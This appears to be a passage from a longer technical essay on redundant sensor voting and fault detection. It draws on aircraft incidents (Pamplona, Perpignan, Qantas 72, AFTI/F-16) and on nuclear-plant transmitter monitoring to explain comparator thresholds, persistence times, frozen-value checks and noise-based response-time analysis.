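The aircraft took off from Bilbao in rain at 07:48. Vane 1's reading stayed at 4.2° from 07:56, and vane 2's stayed at 4.6° from 07:57. According to Airbus, the vanes froze as the aircraft reached about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35 °C. The aircraft kept climbing on autopilot for more than six minutes before the captain noticed that the band marking the protection on his speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the climb from about 800 to 500 feet a minute to let the aircraft accelerate. Accelerating is a sensible response to a low-speed indication,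 but here it raised the Mach number, which lowered the limit further.

At 08:03:52 the crew disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft was at Mach 0.675, where AlphaProt was 4.2°, and the computers had calculated an angle 0.3° higher. The protection takes over at 1° above the limit when the autopilot is engaged, but at the limit itself in manual flight, so it activated at once and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick back up to three-quarters of its travel, but the pitch went from 4.5° nose-up to 3.5° nose-down, and the descent reached about 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet.

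Vane 3 was working throughout. At 08:04:54, 62 seconds after the crew disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected ADR 3 because its angle differed too much from the others. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* attributes this to programming that treated two similar values as the correct ones. That is a fair description of the rejection, but the rejection did not start the dive, because BFU's timings show that the aircraft was already descending. The computers had been using the other two vanes instead of vane 3 all along.

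A median voter would probably not have prevented the dive either. The true angle was below both frozen values, so the median would have been the lower of the two, 4.2°. The limit was also 4.2° when the crew disengaged the autopilot, and it kept falling as the aircraft accelerated to Mach 0.79.

The rejection did mislead the people looking for the fault. The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level, and the crew's handbook had no procedure for the situation. Resetting two of the flight computers changed nothing. The aircraft's fault display showed a failure message for angle-of-attack sensor 3, the good one. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew check the three angles and, if necessary, switch off ADR 3. The crew did so at 08:36, saw no improvement and switched it back on.

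At 08:52, after reviewing the angles, the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen and reading too high. At 08:57 they suggested that switching off ADR 2 might be enough, and the crew tried it at 08:59. With ADR 3 rejected and ADR 2 off, the flight controls changed to Alternate Law, a mode with fewer automatic protections. The angle-of-attack protection switched off, the captain no longer had to pull, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

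The fix worked by removing the function that relied on the angle of attack, without restoring a correct angle. In December 2014 Airbus gave all A320-family crews a similar emergency procedure, which EASA, the European aviation regulator, made mandatory. Crews switch off two of the three ADRs, without having to work out which vanes are stuck.

The sensors' manufacturer later examined all three vanes with BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage. If ice had blocked the two vanes that caused the dive, it had melted by then, so they would have passed a workshop inspection.

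### Perpignan and the A330

Six years earlier, two frozen vanes on an aircraft of the same family had the opposite effect. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. An airline was returning it to its owner at the end of a lease, and the pilots were working through a list of checks. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two investigators at BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, traces the fault to a rinse three days before the crash. Workers had washed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered the casings of two sensors and froze in cruise. The manufacturer's watertightness tests had not necessarily reproduced how the sensors are positioned on the aircraft, although the investigators did not count this as a cause of the crash.

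David and Sartorius describe the two stuck values as identical, while the Flight Safety Foundation, summarising BEA's final report, gives 4.2° and 3.7°. Either way, the readings were normal for cruise. More than half an hour later, at about 4,000 feet, the pilots slowed down to see the protection work. Airbus's manual required an altitude of at least about 10,000 feet for this check and a plan in case the system did not work. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack increased, but the computers still had the cruise value, so the protection never acted. The captain had the stick fully back, and the speed fell to 99 knots.

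The third sensor then triggered the stall warning by itself, as one channel can in 1oo3 voting, even though the other two were stuck at a harmless value. The captain added thrust and tried to lower the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface to its full nose-up position. The aircraft rolled and pitched so violently that its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight-control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to direct law, in which the pilot has to trim by hand, but the captain did not trim. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

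The frozen vanes were only part of the cause. BEA also pointed to the crew's lack of training for such flights and their decision to improvise the check at low altitude. The two cases still show that the same kind of fault can either disable a protection or trigger it falsely. In the terms used for shutdown systems, Perpignan was a dangerous failure and Pamplona a "safe" one. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop safely as a plant can, and the false activation put the A321 into a dive.

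In the third case, there was no healthy vane to outvote. By December 2012, all the angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 had become blocked during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated when the Mach number increased. In *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012), EASA said it suspected the cone-shaped plates around the sensors. The plates were meant to shield the base of the sensors from ice, according to EASA's *Withdrawal Statement PAD 12-147*. EASA had required plates of similar design on the A320 family, but it removed that requirement and later ordered airlines to fit flat plates instead. If its suspicion was right, plates meant to prevent one common cause of failure had introduced another on every sensor.

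### Whether more identical channels would help

Five vanes and a median voter would have been enough at Pamplona if the number of faulty vanes had stayed at two, because the two frozen vanes would have been a minority. AP and colleagues prove that a voter needs at least 2m + 1 channels to identify up to m silently wrong channels by comparison alone, so two faults require five channels. To see why four are too few, suppose that two channels read x, two others read y, and the difference is too large for all four to be healthy. Either pair could be the faulty one, and the readings would be the same in both cases.

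This requirement is stricter than tripping on time. A 2oo4 system with two slow channels trips at 30.2 seconds because two healthy signals are enough, but its comparator cannot identify which pair is slow.

The proof depends on a limit on how many channels become faulty at once, and sensors that freeze at different times can still exceed it. AP and colleagues count a channel as faulty only when its reading is too far from the true value. At Pamplona the vanes froze about a minute apart, but both were presumably close to the true angle when they stuck, and both became wrong as the angle moved away from where they had stopped. A voter monitoring the readings would have encountered the two faults at nearly the same time.

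Any added channels are also exposed to the same rain, wash or badly designed plate. Suppose each vane independently has a one-in-three chance of freezing on a particular flight. The chance that most of them freeze is 26% with three vanes and 21% with five, a modest improvement. If conditions are bad enough to give each vane a two-in-three chance, most of them freeze 74% of the time with three vanes and 79% with five. Extra channels make a faulty majority more likely once the shared cause is more likely than not to disable each channel. Adding identical vanes therefore helps with scattered failures but offers hardly any protection against the weather that froze these.

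### Dissimilar sensors and frozen-value checks

A second make of sensor helps if it resists whatever disables the first. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) reported that certain sensors on A320-family aircraft, including the make on the Pamplona A321, appeared more susceptible to adverse weather than a newer Thales model. It ordered airlines to replace the A321's make with the Thales model in the captain's and first officer's positions, but allowed one sensor of the A321's type to stay in the standby position.

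This probably made a repeat less likely, but it left the voting problem in place. The two Thales vanes now form both the preferred pair and the majority, so if they shared a fault they would still outvote the third vane. To benefit from dissimilar channels, a designer has to give less weight to agreement between channels of the same make. Two identical channels that agree are little better than one at ruling out a fault they share. If they disagree with a third channel of a different make, the vote is closer to one against one than two against one. The system then has no good basis for choosing, and the designer must decide in advance what it does. A plant can trip, and an aircraft can drop the protection, as the A321's crew eventually did.

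The dissimilar source could be an estimate calculated from the aircraft's pitch and climb angle. In steady air, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch minus the climb angle. Near the bottom of the Pamplona dive, the pitch was −3.5° and the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet a minute, or 20 metres a second. At a speed of about 215 metres a second, estimated from the Mach numbers that BFU gives, the flight path pointed about 5.5° downwards, so the real angle of attack was about 2°. The computers were using more than twice that. At Perpignan, the pitch was 18.6° at the moment of the stall warning. An angle of attack of about 4° would have meant a climb of about 2,500 feet a minute, which the altimeters could have disproved. Rising or sinking air upsets such an estimate (2 metres a second shifts it by about half a degree), so it is too rough to replace a vane. But it would have shown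 that two agreeing vanes were wrong, including on the A330, where comparing the vanes with each other could not be relied on.

A frozen-value check compares each channel with its own earlier readings. If a reading has not moved for a set time while flight conditions were changing, the check marks that channel as bad, no matter how many other channels agree with it. The vanes at Pamplona had not moved for more than six minutes before the dive, and those at Perpignan for more than half an hour before the fatal check. A frozen-value check with a one-minute window could have flagged all four vanes in time.

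AP and colleagues prove that a voter needs fewer channels when failed channels can flag themselves as unhealthy, because it no longer has to find those faults by comparison. To tolerate up to two simultaneous failures, the voter needs five channels if neither failed channel flags itself, four if one does, and three if both do. A working frozen-value check would have given the A321's three vanes the protection that otherwise requires five.

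Airbus added this kind of monitoring to its flight computers, although the regulators' documents do not describe the logic. According to the US Department of Transportation, an upgrade for the A320 family called L97+ was meant to improve detection of angle-of-attack sensor blockages, including several at once. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then required a further version, L99, with improved monitoring. FAA estimated that it would cost no more than $8,225 per aircraft, much less than redesigning the sensor installation.

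Detection took more than one attempt on the A330 too. After reports of multiple blockages in 2015, EASA required new software. In *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0246R1* (2018), EASA acknowledged that this software had missed some blockages and required a second upgrade. It did not describe the missed cases, but a healthy vane may hardly move in smooth cruise, and a partly blocked one may still move a little, so any limit on stillness will either reject some good vanes or pass some bad ones. EASA let airlines drop the emergency procedure only on upgraded aircraft with approved combinations of sensors, so it did not rely on the software alone.

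A frozen-value check does not catch slow channels, because their readings keep changing. Two slow channels would pass the check and still outvote the healthy one.

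## Setting alarm thresholds and time windows for disagreement between channels

The comparator has to detect slow channels, and it can do so only during a transient, when healthy channels also disagree slightly. If it acted on every disagreement, it would raise false alarms and might remove good channels from the vote just when they are needed.

To prevent false alarms during transients, designers widen the threshold, require a disagreement to last for a set persistence time, or switch the comparator off until conditions settle. Each of these measures also makes it harder to detect a fault that appears only during transients.

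Switching the comparator off has the most obvious drawback, since it can't detect disagreement while it is off. *Signal selection and fault detection apparatus and method* (Tomlinson and Freeman, 1996), a Boeing patent application for the flight controls of the 777, includes an input that stops fault monitoring but leaves the selection of the output signal running. Tomlinson and Freeman found it useful for radio altimeters when the aircraft banks steeply, and for force sensors in the pilots' controls when the sensors reach their mechanical limits. Healthy sensors give unsuitable readings in those conditions, so little is lost by not comparing them. A plant that switches off its comparator during every fast pressure change loses more, because healthy transmitters still work then and a slow one would stand out.

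### Building a threshold from its parts

The threshold has to exceed the largest difference that two healthy channels can produce. Suppose technicians calibrate each pressure channel to within 0.5% of span, so two healthy channels may differ by 1%. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1%, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14%, and an allowance of 0.5% covers about 3.5 standard deviations. Adding this allowance to the 1% gives a threshold of 1.5% at constant pressure.

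The rest depends on how fast the pressure changes. If the plant accepts time constants from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, two healthy channels on a settled ramp can differ by 0.2 seconds times the rate. Skew, the difference in time between the samples being compared, adds its own length times the rate. At 10% of span per second, 50 milliseconds of skew adds 0.5%. For a rate of r% per second, the threshold in percent of span is

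threshold = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2r + 0.05r = 1.5 + 0.25r

Adding the worst cases like this is cautious, because the differences are rarely all in the same direction at once. Combining them statistically would give a lower threshold and a few more false alarms.

The 2% threshold in the earlier examples is enough when the pressure changes by up to 2% a second. If the pressure can normally change by 10% a second, a fixed threshold has to be 4%. The table shows how long it takes with each threshold to detect the slow channel from the earlier examples, which has a time constant of 4.2 seconds instead of the healthy 0.2 seconds.

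| Threshold | Rise at 0.5% a second | 1% a second | 2% a second | 10% a second | Healthy channels can exceed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 2% | never | 3.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.4 s | above 2% a second |
| Fixed at 4% | never | never | 3.1 s | 0.6 s | above 10% a second |
| 1.5 + 0.25r | 7.2 s | 2.6 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s | no |

The threshold that grows with the rate is the best of the three, but its coefficient must be chosen carefully. The coefficient of 0.25 is in seconds, and the comparator can't detect a lag difference shorter than that. On a settled ramp of r% a second, a channel that lags the others by d seconds differs from them by dr%, which exceeds the threshold only if d is more than 0.25 and r is more than 1.5/(d − 0.25). For the slow channel, d is 4 seconds, so the comparator detects it on any long ramp faster than 0.4% a second. If an engineer raised the coefficient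 to 4 seconds to stop false alarms, the comparator would miss the slow channel at every rate.

The comparator also has to measure the rate from noisy readings. With samples 50 milliseconds apart and the noise assumed above, subtracting one reading from the next gives a typical error of 2.8% a second, which moves the threshold by 0.7%. Smoothing reduces the error but delays the widening of the threshold, so healthy channels may exceed it as a transient begins. Taking the rate from the median is also safer than taking it from the channel under test, because an erratic channel would widen its own threshold.

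Skew is the easiest part to remove. If every sample has an accurate timestamp, the comparator can estimate channel A's value at the moment channel B was sampled. For example, if A reads 50.0% and then 51.0% 100 milliseconds later, and B is sampled midway between, the comparator compares B with 50.5%. This reduces the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.2 seconds. The comparison has to wait for A's next sample, but this does not delay the trip signal.

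Aligning the readings by searching for the time shift that gives the best match would be a mistake. On a settled ramp, a 4-second shift makes the slow channel match a healthy one almost perfectly, so the alignment would remove the fault from the residual unless someone also checked the size of the shift.

### Unsynchronised computers on the AFTI/F-16

Running all the channels on a common clock also removes most of the skew. The contractor for the AFTI/F-16, an experimental American fighter with three digital flight-control computers, decided against this because it believed synchronisation would create a single point of failure that lightning or electromagnetic interference could trigger. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes the consequences.

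To limit the skew, the computers sampled their sensors at four times the basic control rate of 64 cycles a second. The designers' worst case was a pilot going from no command to full command in 0.1 seconds, a rate of 1,000% a second. At that rate the input changes by 15.6% in one control cycle and 3.9% in a quarter of a cycle, which agrees with Mackall's figure of less than 4% between channels.

The computers also compared their calculated commands for the tail and other control surfaces. The threshold was originally 15% of full scale, with a persistence time of four cycles, or about 62 milliseconds. Healthy computers differed too much during manoeuvres, so the designers raised the threshold by the amount the command had changed over the previous cycle. If a command had just changed by 5%, the threshold became 20%. The coefficient in the formula above was therefore one cycle, about 16 milliseconds,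 roughly the largest skew between two unsynchronised computers running at the same rate.

Such wide thresholds let large errors through. A fault of 15% could move the horizontal tail by 3.75°, and at low altitude and high speed the resulting jolt would exceed 3 g, well beyond the specification. The actuators' own fault detection would have reacted to differences between the computers, so all three computers normally sent the actuators channel B's command. Mackall observes that the triple system then behaved like a single-channel system as long as the differences stayed within the thresholds.

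The thresholds still did not prevent false alarms. Before flight 44, the system had reported a failure in a single branch three times, and the programme had accepted the risk that random skew might make several channels appear to fail. On flight 44, a switch in the control software coincided with unusual flight conditions, and the three computers started their integrators (running totals used in the control calculations) from slightly different air data. Their commands diverged until each computer declared the other two failed, although no hardware had failed.

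The aircraft should then have changed to its analogue backup, but the software didn't select it. The designers had considered two simultaneous failures impossible and had not provided for them. The pilot could not reset the system but landed safely with one computer in control.

A threshold based on rate and skew would not have covered this case. It is valid only if the difference between healthy channels disappears when the movement stops, but integrators can preserve that difference or let it grow. Software switches can also magnify a tiny difference if one computer's reading falls just above the switching point and another's falls just below.

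A switch in the AFTI/F-16's roll control caused a false failure report. Engineers changed the software so that the computers would vote on the switch position, and the change passed its tests. The false report recurred on the first flight that repeated the manoeuvre, because a coding error meant the software was still using the old, unvoted value. The tests had missed the error because the timing between computers was random and the simulation left out sensor noise. Mackall called the design untestable because nobody could try every possible time relationship between the three computers.

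Synchronised computers can still disagree after a disturbance. *Equalization in Redundant Channels* (Tulpule, Collins and colleagues, 1988), a patent for aircraft controls, describes computers that work in step on the same voted inputs and produce bit-for-bit identical results, so they can be compared without allowing for skew. But if one computer briefly loses power, it restarts with different values stored in its filters and switches, and its output can diverge enough to look like a failure. The remedy is to copy the stored values from a good channel, in the order the calculations use them. If the restarted channel still can't be made to match, it has a real fault.

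### How long a disagreement must last

Suppose the comparator on the example plant has a fixed threshold of 2% and a persistence time of 5 seconds. During a 10-second ramp at 1% a second, the gap between the slow channel and a healthy one passes 2% after 3.1 seconds, and the alarm comes 5 seconds later, at 8.1 seconds. The gap stays above 2% for about 9.6 seconds, until 2.7 seconds after the ramp ends. If the ramp lasts only 5 seconds, the gap is above 2% for about 3.5 seconds and there is no alarm. At this rate, the ramp has to last about 6.1 seconds to raise an alarm.

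When the pressure changes faster, the slow channel's error shows sooner, but the comparator still alarms only after the full 5 seconds. At 5% a second, the alarm comes after 5.6 seconds, when the pressure has risen by 28% of span. If the rise started at 50%, the pressure would reach the plant's 80% trip setting less than half a second after the alarm.

A simple timer also resets after each ramp, so a hundred 5-second ramps would raise no alarm. *Apparatus for selecting a valid signal*, a US patent on sensor monitoring that goes back to a 1991 application, replaces the timer with a running total. Failed checks raise the total, later passes lower it, and the monitor declares a fault when the total reaches a limit.

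Suppose the total rises by 1 for each second of disagreement, falls by 0.1 for each second of agreement, and triggers the alarm at 5. The first 5-second ramp leaves it at 3.5. If the channels then agree for 10 seconds, the total falls to 2.5, and a similar ramp triggers the alarm after another 2.5 seconds of disagreement. If they instead agree for 35 seconds, the total returns to zero. In a plant that sees one fast transient a month, no reasonable setting would keep the total above zero from one transient to the next, so an engineer would have to keep a record of short disagreements instead.

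The patent lets a failed signal return to use once the total has fallen to its starting value, but only a limited number of times. Tomlinson and Freeman similarly allow a limited number of recorded faults to clear, which keeps airlines from sending working units for repair. Such a limit is needed to catch a slow channel permanently, because the channel looks normal again soon after every transient.

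### Qantas flight 72

While a comparator checks whether a disagreement lasts, the control system still needs a value to use. The method for supplying that value failed on 7 October 2008 on a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The aircraft abruptly pitched down twice, injuring at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, traces the event to one of the three units that supply air and motion data. The unit had begun to send spikes, which are brief, wildly wrong values, among its normal readings.

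The flight computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings with their median 25 times a second. They rejected a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its reading was too far from the median for more than 1 second. For control, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change. If either sensor's reading was too far from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

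When the 1.2 seconds were up, they took one new average of sensors 1 and 2, without limiting its rate of change or checking it against sensor 3. A single short spike would be over by then and do no harm, but a second spike present at that moment went into the calculation. Since each spike lasted less than a second, the persistence rule never rejected the unit.

Before the first pitch-down, the true angle of attack was about 2.3°. A spike of 50.6° on sensor 1 raised the average to 26°, and two stall protections together commanded 10° of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement by simulating a second spike that continued for about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended.

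A plain median of the three sensors would have ignored all of these spikes, but Airbus didn't use one because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. Something similar happened on an A340 test flight in December 1991, when the original software rejected sensor 1 although it was correct. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed. The hold was intended to protect a healthy channel during a transient, but it also allowed bad data from a faulty channel to get past the comparator.

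The length of the hold was a compromise. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so the software had to take a new reading before it could start another hold. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had few, if any. Its safety assessment considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, this is the only known case in which such spikes led to an unwanted pitch-down.

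Nobody could practically test every combination of inputs to such a complex system, as Airbus told the investigators, but this fault depended on a time written into the software. If each spike lasts 0.4 seconds, the second gets through when it starts between about 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first. A test that varied the spacing from zero to 2 seconds in steps of 0.2 would have found the fault in about ten runs, if someone had thought to test pairs of spikes.

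Skew also produced false fault reports on this flight. Each flight computer had two halves that repeated the same calculation and checked each other. To make the monitoring more robust, Airbus had left their clocks unsynchronised so that the halves would use slightly different samples. The halves registered the end of the hold at different moments and disagreed for long enough to report faults, although the computers were working as designed. During the second pitch-down, these reports led the system to drop one of the two protections, and the elevators moved about 6° instead of 10°.

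The ATSB records that Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added other checks. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the new software by November 2009.

### Catching small oscillations on the Boeing 777

Some faults are dangerous even when they are much smaller than the normal differences between healthy sensors. Tomlinson and Freeman were concerned with a sensor signal that oscillates slightly. If the flight controls follow it, they can shake the aircraft at one of its structure's natural frequencies, possibly for the rest of the flight. A threshold wide enough to allow for ordinary calibration differences would miss the oscillation, and a narrower one would raise false alarms.

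The inventors remove the steady differences between channels before comparing them. For each channel, an integrator gradually builds up a correction that cancels the channel's average offset from the selected middle reading. The comparator then applies a variable threshold to the remaining difference. Limits on the speed and size of the correction help to keep it from cancelling a real fault. The inventors say that the system can detect faults smaller than 10% of the static tolerance, with false alarms "very improbable". If healthy sensors may differ by 1% of span, the system would detect an error of less than 0.1% of span. These claims come from a patent application and describe intended performance rather than results in service.

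The same idea would help with the slow pressure channel. Removing the calibration differences would lower the threshold in the example from 1.5 + 0.25r to 0.5 + 0.25r. If the correction can change by at most 0.1% a second, the comparator would flag the slow channel within 2.7 seconds on a ramp of 0.5% a second, compared with 7.2 seconds without the correction. A fixed 2% threshold would never flag it. The comparator has to flag the channel while the gap is still growing, because on a long, settled ramp the lag looks like a constant offset, which the correction would eventually remove.

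The correction would also absorb slow drift, which gave early warning of some of the leaking Rosemount transmitters. Maintenance staff would need to record the size of the correction to see that drift.

### Calculating false alarms and missed faults

The allowance of 3.5 standard deviations for noise was a judgement. *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, by Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, shows how to calculate the effect of such a choice. The method uses a model of the sensors, the noise and the possible faults to calculate the probability of an alarm at a chosen threshold, both when there is a fault and when there isn't.

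In one example, an aircraft compares two altitude sensors 20 times a second during a gentle climb, with a threshold of 9 metres. The modelled fault is a sudden constant error in one pressure reading, equivalent to about 28 metres. At each sample, the chance of detecting a fault is 0.9995 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.0271. At 20 samples a second, this means a false alarm roughly every 2 seconds.

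Requiring the disagreement to persist for several samples before raising an alarm makes false alarms from noise rare. If the noise in each sample is independent, as it is in this model, the chance that five healthy samples in a row exceed the threshold is 0.0271⁵. False alarms then occur about once in 41 days of continuous operation, and the comparator detects the fault only a quarter of a second later. Disagreement caused by lag or skew lasts as long as the quantity keeps changing, so suppressing those false alarms would require a persistence time longer than the transient. The comparator would then also miss a slow channel.

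Wheeler and colleagues also analyse an aircraft with only one altitude sensor, which checks the sensor's reading against an altitude calculated from airspeed and angle of climb. Small errors accumulate in the calculation, so a filter removes the constant part of the difference between the two altitudes. They warn that this could hide small constant faults. The probability that a fault is present and undetected at a given moment settles at 4.5 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for the two-sensor system. False alarms are somewhat rarer than in the two-sensor system.

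These figures apply only to the faults in the model. If one sensor in the two-sensor example is instead 4 seconds slow, it reads only 1.6 metres low, because the aircraft climbs at about 0.4 metres a second. The false-alarm rate implies that the noise in the difference between the sensors has a standard deviation of about 4.1 metres. The chance of an alarm at any one sample is therefore about 3.9%, hardly more than the 2.7% for two healthy sensors. With the five-sample rule, the comparator would flag the slow sensor about once in a week of continuous climbing.

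## Finding slow and frozen sensors from normal operating data

An engineer with recorded data can compare channels weeks later, subtract the differences that already existed under steady conditions and combine data from several transients, whereas a comparator has to judge a disagreement within seconds, while the pressure is still changing. The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, which gives three examples of how to check a sensor while the reactor is running: disturbing the measured quantity, feeding the sensor a substitute signal, or cross-checking it against channels with a known relationship to it. Cross-checking does not disturb the plant, and neither does analysing the small fluctuations in a channel's own signal.

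### Measuring lag in recorded transients

Records of fast changes are the best place to look for slow channels. An example is a trip that drops the pressure from 60% to 40% of span in about 10 seconds. The engineer first puts all the records on one clock. If two computers stored the readings and their clocks differ by half a second, every channel on one of them appears half a second late. The engineer can correct this by lining up the records on an event that both computers logged, such as the trip signal.

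The next step is to subtract the steady difference between the two channels and add up the gap that remains over the whole transient. For a first-order sensor, integrating τ dy/dt = x − y from one steady level to another gives τ times the total change. The area between a healthy reading y1 and a slow reading y2 is therefore

∫(y1 − y2) dt = (τ2 − τ1) × total change

With time constants of 0.2 and 4.2 seconds and a change of 20%, the area is 80 percent-seconds, and dividing by 20 gives a lag difference of 4 seconds. The path between the two levels doesn't matter, so an irregular plant upset works as well as a clean ramp. But an error of 0.1% in the steady difference, accumulated over a minute, adds 6 percent-seconds and shifts the calculated lag difference by 0.3 seconds.

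Power Magazine's *Accurately measure the dynamic response of pressure instruments* describes what happened when a reactor coolant pump tripped. One flow transmitter followed the falling flow quickly, while its neighbour responded extremely slowly. Later analysis confirmed that the slow transmitter had lost oil, the fault that caused the Rosemount failures.

A lag difference does not always indicate a fault. In another plant, one of two redundant level transmitters was about ten times faster than the other because they came from different manufacturers. Like the comparator, the method also misses a slowdown that all the channels share.

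### Comparing readings at several levels

Start-ups are usually too gradual to reveal lag. If the pressure rises by 60% of span in four hours, a lag of 4 seconds produces a gap of less than 0.02%, which is too small to distinguish from calibration differences of up to 1%. But the channels can be compared at many levels during a start-up, rather than at the single level available in steady full-power data.

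Suppose a pressure channel reads 3% of span too high at zero, and its reading rises by only 0.95% for each 1% rise in pressure. The two errors cancel at 60% of span, where the plant normally runs, so the channel agrees with the others there. At 20% it reads 22%, and an engineer can see the fault in the start-up record. At the 80% trip setting it would read 79%, so it would trip late.

Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), an American company that sells sensor testing to nuclear plants, has built a calibration programme on this comparison. Its software collects readings during start-up, normal operation and shutdown, averages the redundant channels and flags any transmitter whose readings differ too much from the average. Technicians then calibrate only the flagged transmitters at the next outage.

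Sizewell B, a British reactor, ran this monitoring alongside manual calibration, so AMS could compare the two. According to the NRC, the two methods agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the monitoring flagged a transmitter that passed manual calibration. In the remaining 0.5%, the monitoring missed a transmitter that failed manual calibration.

The 17.7% matters little, because a plant without monitoring would have calibrated those transmitters anyway. The 0.5% is a share of all calibrations, including those of good transmitters, so the share of bad transmitters missed depends on how many had drifted out of tolerance. If one in 10 had drifted, which is roughly AMS's estimate for nuclear plants in general, the monitoring missed one bad transmitter in 20. If only one in 50 had drifted, it missed one in four.

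The average is also useless as a reference if all the channels drift together. AMS found no sign of this at Sizewell B or in its comparisons of several hundred calibrations elsewhere. Its method still requires calibrating at least one transmitter in each group after a fixed maximum interval, which AMS calls a "backstop".

Normal operating data can also miss faults at the top of the range. NRC notes that the measured quantity commonly never reaches the trip setting during start-up, operation or shutdown. A start-up that ends at 60% wouldn't reveal the fault in the earlier example, where a channel can't read above 70%. AMS's method requires assessing the part of the range that the plant doesn't use, and keeps an instrument on periodic calibration if there is too little assurance about that part.

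A more basic limitation is that drift monitoring can miss faults that make a sensor slow. AMS concluded that it could identify 31 of the 35 transmitter failure modes in two industry analyses. The others are a change in the viscosity of the fill oil, which can affect all three transmitter types in the analyses, and blockage of the small holes through which oil flows in one type. Both affect how easily the oil moves, so they affect how fast the transmitter responds. NRC accepted the gap partly because periodic calibration doesn't test for these faults either. That is a fair argument for replacing calibration with drift monitoring, but the faults would still go undetected.

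### Measuring speed from noise

Noise analysis measures each channel separately, so it can find a slow group as well as a single slow channel. Even at constant power, the pressure fluctuates slightly because of turbulence and vibration. AMS's *Response Time Testing of Nuclear Plant Thermocouples and Pressure Transmitters* (2011) adds random heat transfer in the reactor core as a cause. A sensor follows the gentle fluctuations and smooths out the quick ones, and a slow sensor smooths out more of them. For a first-order sensor, the share of the fluctuations' power that reaches the output at frequency f is

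1/(1 + (2πfτ)²)

The share of signal power that a sensor passes falls to one half at its break frequency, 1/(2πτ), where τ is the sensor's time constant. This frequency is about 0.80 Hz for the healthy sensor and 0.038 Hz for the slow one. At 1 Hz, the healthy sensor passes 39% of the power and the slow one passes 0.14%.

H.M. Hashemian, the president of AMS, describes the procedure in Power Magazine. Technicians record about an hour of signal from each transmitter or group, at 1,000 or 2,000 samples a second. They remove the constant part and amplify the rest. Software splits the record into blocks and discards any with missing data, a saturated signal or other abnormalities. It then calculates the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency. According to AMS's *Noise Analysis* (2022), the analyst fits a mathematical model of the sensor to this spectrum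 and calculates the response time from the fitted model. For a first-order sensor, this means finding the break frequency f and calculating the response time as τ = 1/(2πf).

The blocks have to be long enough to contain the slow fluctuations. A 10-second block contains nothing below 0.1 Hz, so it would miss the slow sensor's break at 0.038 Hz and show only the falling part of its spectrum. A 200-second block has points every 0.005 Hz, seven of them below the break, and an hour provides 18 such blocks to average. Sampling must also be fast enough to locate the healthy sensor's break at 0.80 Hz. A plant computer that stores one reading a second is too slow, because its data can't show frequencies above 0.5 Hz.

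A second calculation fits the sequence of readings directly with an autoregressive model, a formula that predicts each reading from those before it. If the process noise has no pattern of its own and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, each reading from the healthy sensor retains on average 61% of the previous reading's deviation from the mean, compared with 98% for the slow sensor. This fraction equals e^(−0.1/τ), so the analyst can solve for τ. Models of real transmitters need more terms, and analysts typically average the results of the two calculations.

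### How noise analysis can give a wrong answer

The calculation attributes the whole shape of the spectrum to the sensor, which is correct only if the process noise is equally strong at all the frequencies that matter. If the process fluctuates slowly, the sensor appears slower than it is. For example, if the strength of the process noise falls to half at 0.3 Hz, a simple reading of the half-power point would give about 0.6 seconds for the healthy sensor instead of 0.2, and 4.3 seconds for the slow one instead of 4.2.

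Hashemian considers this error acceptable because it is conservative: it makes a sensor look worse than it is. But it can also hide a change in a very fast sensor. With the same process noise, a fourfold slowing from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds would raise the result only from 0.54 to 0.59 seconds. The method would still easily detect the slow sensor in the example.

Resonances are more dangerous because they can make a sensor look faster than it is. If the process or the sensing line amplifies fluctuations near some frequency, the spectrum may begin to fall at a higher frequency than it would with the sensor alone. Power Magazine's article on sensing lines reports laboratory tests in which air in the line both caused a resonance and lowered the break frequency, so an analyst has to interpret the whole curve.

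The analyst also has to know how many separate lags the sensor has. Suppose the slow channel has two lags of 2.1 seconds, one in the sensing line and one in the transmitter. On a long ramp it runs 4.2 seconds late, like the original. But its power spectrum falls to half at 0.049 Hz, and an analyst who assumed a single lag would calculate 3.3 seconds. The analyst can distinguish two lags from one by the steeper fall at high frequencies, where two lags cut the power by a factor of 10,000 for each tenfold rise in frequency, compared with 100 for one lag. A pure delay, such as the 21 milliseconds a pressure wave takes to travel along 30 metres of water-filled line, leaves the power spectrum unchanged.

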